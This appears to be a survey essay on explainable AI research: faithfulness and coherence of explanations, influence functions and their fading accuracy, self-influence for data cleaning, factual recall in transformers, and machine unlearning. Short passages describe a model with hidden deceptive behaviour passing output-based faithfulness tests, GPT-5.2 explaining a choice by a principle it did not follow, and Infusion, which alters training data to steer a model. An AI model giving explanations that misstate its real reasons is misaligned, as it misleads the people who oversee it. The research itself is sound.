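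In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it would make systematic errors, and asked 42 participants to predict rentals better than it did. One group could question a conversational assistant with access to the model, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants had an average error of 99 rentals, against the model's 121, but the two groups did equally well. The study is preliminary and too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the assistant. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, so giving people the means to question a system does not ensure that they will look for contradictions.

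### Can a coherent mental model be false?

In 2020 Bastings and Filippova described faithfulness as a key concern for model developers, but two years later they co-wrote a paper arguing that an explanation can succeed without it. This is partly because the two papers consider different users, though the 2022 definition covers anyone who receives an explanation. Developers form mental models too, and Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which computer science students, like non-experts, attributed human-like mental abilities to AI.

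The two positions are closer than they seem because coherence is a stricter standard than plausibility. An explanation that convinces people but leads them to expect the wrong behaviour is not coherent. Jacovi and colleagues argue, with some reservations, that existing tests of faithfulness actually measure coherence. Their examples include simulatability, which is how well people can predict a system's decisions, and the planted-shortcut protocol, whose results they consider informative only for texts that contain the planted tokens.

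A false mental model can still predict a classifier's output correctly in most cases. A developer might believe that the classifiers described above, which largely ignore the rest of a film review once it contains "3 out of 10", weigh all the praise and complaints in the text. Since most reviewers give low ratings to films they criticize, the developer would still predict the right output for most reviews. The prediction would fail only on an unusual text, such as a glowing review with a rating of 3.

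Jacovi and colleagues accept that nobody can search for contradictions forever, so they make coherence depend on a finite search budget. If a "sufficient enough" search finds no contradictions, the explanation counts as "correct enough". They consider the size of the budget a question for society or regulators and leave it to future research.

This standard is reasonable for many everyday uses, but less so for a developer checking a model for shortcuts, because thousands of ordinary reviews would use up the budget without revealing the rule. A faithful heat map could highlight the rating in the first review that contained one, before any prediction had looked wrong. The developer would then know which unusual reviews to write as tests. The definition may not require faithfulness, but in this case it makes the search for contradictions much shorter.

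Some researchers doubt that a model's behaviour alone can show whether an explanation is faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of a model's outputs measure only whether those outputs are consistent with one another. A model with a hidden, deceptive behaviour could pass them, so researchers would also have to examine its internal computation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that when little can be observed, explanations can become more internally consistent as they reflect the real causes less. Internal consistency is a weaker condition than agreement with new behaviour, but the warning applies to any search with a very small budget.

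Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a search of this kind on a large scale. They asked 18 language models to answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

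gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, is a gain of 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. However, about 5% to 15% of them misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men. Because the predictors were language models, the study doesn't show whether people would learn as much from the explanations.

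Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, while Jacovi and colleagues would call it a test of coherence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) offer a way to handle such differences in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They prove that common faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and trace this to choices that the general definition leaves open. Before testing an explanation, an evaluator has to state the explanation's claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. For the highlight on "Mexican", the claim might be that the classifier responds to nationality. "Best Indian I've ever had!" would then be a relevant test, and the evaluator could limit the search to reviews that differ only in nationality.

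## Training data, stored facts and unlearning, 2023–2025

Researchers can test an explanation only if they know what it implies about the model. Influence functions are a standard way to trace a prediction back to individual training examples, such as the tiger picture described above. Researchers had generally taken a high influence score to mean that deleting the example and retraining the model would change the prediction. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores support a much narrower claim.

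### The first-order formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ), which measures its errors on the training data. To change the weight of one training example x, a developer can add a multiple ε of that example's own loss and train on L(θ) + ε·ℓ(x; θ) instead. A negative ε reduces the example's weight. If θ(ε) stands for the parameters at the end of this altered training, the loss on a test example z changes by approximately

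ℓ(z; θ(ε)) − ℓ(z; θ(0)) ≈ ε · θ′(0) · ∇ℓ(z; θ(0))

The right-hand side multiplies the change in weight, how much the parameters respond to that change, and how much the test loss responds to the parameters. The formula is first-order because it follows a straight line from the original parameters.

Methods differ in how they estimate θ′(0). The classical estimate from statistics is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x; θ(0)), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Suppose a model has one parameter and L(θ) = (θ − 2)², so that training ends at 2. For an extra example with loss (θ − 5)², the formula predicts a shift of 3ε. With ε = 0.01, the predicted shift is 0.03 and the exact shift is 0.0297.

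Influence functions work well for linear models. For deep networks, Schioppa and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that compared influence rankings with rankings from leave-some-out retraining, in which researchers remove some training examples, retrain the model and measure what changed. The two rankings correlated poorly, and how well they agreed depended heavily on training settings. These results cast doubt on influence scores both as explanations and as debugging tools.

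### Five assumptions

To find out what had gone wrong, Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind the method. They found a way round four of them.

The classical derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that each ε leads to exactly one θ(ε). A neural network's loss is not convex, but Schioppa and colleagues prove that the derivation doesn't require convexity. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then for every small ε the altered loss has exactly one point nearby where its own gradient is zero, and the classical formula describes how that point moves as ε changes.

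Another assumption is that the Hessian can be inverted reliably. In neural networks, most of its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along its main directions, are close to zero, so inverting it magnifies small errors. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the eigenvalues. This could not work for the ResNet image classifier tested in the paper, because the constant was about 0.0001 and the lowest eigenvalue was about −5. The paper recommends an earlier method that uses only the directions with the largest curvature and holds the other parameters fixed.

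The classical formula also ignores the path that training takes. A matching point may exist near the old one without retraining ever arriving there. TracIn, a popular alternative, follows the path by multiplying gradients at saved checkpoints, but it assumes that the effects of the training steps simply add up. In a sum the order of the steps makes no difference, whereas in real training a change at step 10 alters the starting point of step 11 and of every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term. With learning rate ηₜ at step t, the response of the parameters after T steps is

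−Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(x; θₜ) − Σₜ ηₜ Hₜ θₜ′(0)

TracIn includes only the first sum. The second sum contains the response accumulated by step t, so the response can compound.

This leads to the remaining assumption, that the change in the parameters stays small enough for a straight-line approximation. Imagine two training runs that differ only in the weight of one example. After one step their parameters differ slightly, so the next batch gives them slightly different gradients, which push them further apart. If a gap between the parameters can produce a gap at most A times as large between the gradients, each step multiplies the existing gap by up to 1 + ηₜA and adds a new push from the reweighted example. Over many steps this gives

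gap ≤ C·ε·S·(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far and C limits how much the reweighting can change a gradient.

An upper bound does not show that runs actually separate this fast, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the gap. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training from a checkpoint, keeping everything else identical. The gap grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, S, quickly at first and then at a slower rate. For BERT fine-tuned on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the gap well in the slower phase, with slopes between 30 and 130. At a slope of 30, the gap grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, each time S increases by 0.1. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, that takes 10,000 steps.

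A better estimate of θ′(0) cannot remove this limit, because θ′(0) describes only the start of the curve. For any fixed number of steps, the bound is still proportional to ε, so the formula should hold if the change is small enough. But the change must be smaller the longer training runs, and deleting an example is a change of fixed size.

### How quickly influence fades

If this diagnosis is right, influence scores should predict the first steps of altered training and then lose accuracy. To test this, Schioppa and colleagues took a checkpoint and selected 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they subtracted a hundredth of its loss and resumed training, with the same batches in the same order as in an unaltered run. At every step, they recorded how much the loss on each test example differed between the two runs. They correlated these 512 differences with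 the influence scores computed at the start. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation declined more slowly, though it never exceeded about 0.3 for the TracIn scores. Part of the difference may come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. BERT's scores also faded more slowly when it was fine-tuned with the ResNet's simpler optimizer.

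They also found that conjugate gradient, the usual procedure for applying the inverse Hessian, gave scores with no predictive power at any step, because it requires every eigenvalue to be positive. A related procedure without that requirement gave useful scores. A researcher using conjugate gradient could therefore blame influence functions for a failure of the numerical method.

The experiment covers two fairly small models, so developers cannot use it to work out how many steps they have in another one. The weak peak for ResNet also suggests that divergence is not the only source of error. Still, the theory and the measurements both lead to the main conclusion that influence scores predict the effect of brief fine-tuning. Schioppa and colleagues say that researchers should therefore test the scores on brief fine-tuning rather than on retraining from scratch, report accuracy at each step,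 and keep the order of the batches fixed.

Under this narrower claim, influence functions lose much of their appeal as explanations. A developer usually wants to know which examples led to the model's current behavior, but the scores show which examples would change the model from its current state. The difference resembles the one between contribution and sensitivity in salience methods.

### Correcting a mistake in fifty steps

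The narrower claim is still useful for debugging. Schioppa and colleagues tried to correct wrong predictions one at a time, fine-tuning for at most 50 steps on 50 influential training examples. In one version they used the proponents, the examples that most supported the wrong prediction, and relabeled them with the desired answer. In the other they used the opponents, the examples that counted most against the prediction, with their original labels. For comparison, they relabeled random examples with the same label as the wrong prediction.

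On SST2, both versions corrected far more mistakes than the random examples did. On CIFAR10, relabeling proponents raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%, and training on opponents did not help. With ten classes, an example can count against the wrong answer without supporting the right one, and only 54% of the opponents had the desired label.

A successful correction does not prove that the proponents were faulty, since many of them may have had the right label before the experimenters changed it. The result shows that the scores identify examples that strongly influence the prediction, as expected from the theory. The experimenters also counted how many of 50 other predictions stayed the same, but did not check whether the correction carried over to similar texts.

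### Influence functions in large language models

Work on much larger models has found similar weaknesses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. It also describes Infusion, a method that alters influential examples to change a model's behaviour. Infusion's effects on language models shrink with longer training. The paper itself compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples, and tracks the effects throughout training, much as Schioppa and colleagues had recommended.

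The older interpretation has survived. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents influence scores as a practical substitute for leaving out one example and retraining, which usually takes too much computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, checked its attributions by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Schioppa and colleagues would not expect influence scores to do well on such a check. But a researcher who studies how models learn grammar wants to know what a model would have learned from different data, and brief fine-tuning cannot answer that. Retraining remains the right test, even if influence functions predict its result poorly.

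*Under the Influence* (2026) raises a problem separate from fading. A training text may score highly because it shares with the query a feature that tends to occur alongside the property of interest, rather than the property itself. Earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check for this, so the study tests directly whether high-scoring texts have the property. Even if a score perfectly predicted the effect of fine-tuning, a developer might still not know what the two examples have in common, as with the tiger.

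### Self-influence and noisy data

A training example also influences the model's loss on itself. If removing an example would greatly increase the model's loss on it, the model probably could not infer the answer from the rest of the data and had to memorise it. High self-influence might therefore indicate a wrong label. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) asked whether self-influence scores are stable enough to rely on, and whether they can be used to find the errors that people find.

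Bejan and colleagues trained the same question-answering model twice, changing the batch size, the order of the data and the random starting point. The two lists of the 10% most self-influential examples overlapped by 78% to 88%, depending on the method and the layers used. An earlier study of ordinary influence scores had found an overlap of at most 33%. Self-influence was less stable across models. When they switched to a larger version of the model, the rank correlation for scores from the last layers fell from 0.93 to 0.43. The scores therefore depend partly on the model and are not a fixed property of the data.

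When Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10% of the examples, 94% of these planted errors ranked in the top 30% by self-influence. They then looked at 205 examples that experts had already checked. None of those with naturally wrong labels ranked in the top 20%, and most of them had low or middling scores. The expert sample is small, but it shows that a method can find planted errors easily and miss real ones, which is also relevant to the tests with planted shortcuts.

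Removing the highest-scoring examples had mixed results. On a very noisy set of German–English translations from the web, training on only the lowest-scoring 10% raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 21.4 to 30.5. On the fairly clean question-answering data, removing 10% slightly lowered accuracy on similar questions. Bejan and colleagues did better with an algorithm that divides the data by self-influence and learns during training how often to draw on each part. It reached 31.4 on the translations without a manually chosen cut-off. These gains come from reweighting large parts of a dataset, not from predicting how one example will affect one prediction, so they do not contradict the fading result.

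### How a model recalls a fact

Bastings and Filippova had rejected attention weights as explanations, but they later joined two colleagues to study what attention does inside a model. Their paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), examines how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They set chosen attention weights to zero across several neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell, rather than treating the weights as importance scores. They ran this test on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries for each.

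The experiments suggest three stages:

1. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject ("Beats Music") gathers information about it. Switching off early MLP sublayers, which process each position separately, removed about 88% of the related words that this vector encoded.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position. Blocking it reduced the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
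3. In the middle and upper layers, the final position draws the answer from the subject. Blocking this connection reduced the probability by up to 60%, or 40% when the researchers left the first token of the text connected.

In the last stage, the answer often comes from attention. For 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the update from attention in at least one layer already had the model's answer as its top word. Geva and colleagues also found some subject–answer pairs stored in the parameters of attention heads, which, unlike attention weights, are fixed after training.

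Blocking attention gives stronger evidence about its role than a heat map does, because it changes the computation and shows what depends on it. But information can travel between positions in earlier layers, before the block begins, and the study covers only answers the models got right. The account also does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT models but finds that Qwen models hold facts more in attention. Knowing where a fact is stored also may not help anyone change it. Geva and colleagues cite a study that successfully edited facts in parts of a model where localization methods had not placed them.

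### Unlearning and oversight

Courts and regulators may ask a company to remove something from a model. Machine unlearning refers to methods meant to do this without discarding the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) compares what these methods do with what policymakers hope they will do. It is a joint policy position by 37 authors from machine learning, law and related fields. Filippova is one of eight marked as first authors, so the paper does not represent her views alone. It offers no theory of explanation.

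The paper's central distinction is between removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. The surest way to remove data is to delete it and train a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive. Even this does not guarantee that the content will stay out of the outputs. The extended version gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked, because the character appears in some of the licensed personal photographs.

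Suppression, by contrast, may leave the information in the parameters, where another prompt could bring it out. Developers usually test suppression by asking the model questions and checking that the unwanted content no longer appears, but this is evidence only about those outputs. A user can also supply missing information in the prompt and let the model work out the rest. Cooper and colleagues add that no method applied to a model can control what people do with harmless-looking outputs, and that both removal and suppression can damage unrelated knowledge.

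Cooper and colleagues consider a legal argument that has the same problem as influence functions. A company accused of copying an artist's work might train a second model without that work and show that it still produces similar images. Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies or derivative works may remain in the data. Different images would be weak evidence for the artist too, since two models trained on identical data can differ. Schioppa and colleagues could reduce this problem by fixing the order of the batches, but that controls only chance differences and does not stop the runs from diverging.

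Of these four works, only the unlearning paper deals with oversight at any length. It discusses judges, privacy regulators and dangerous capabilities, but focuses on whether a technical method can satisfy a legal or safety demand. Schioppa and colleagues address developers who want to correct mistakes, Bejan and colleagues people who clean datasets, and Geva and colleagues researchers who want to locate or edit facts. None of the four works tests whether an outside inspector could use an explanation to detect a dangerous model. An inspector who relied on training-data attribution would also have to check how a company chose its method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, even after other methods have failed to support it.
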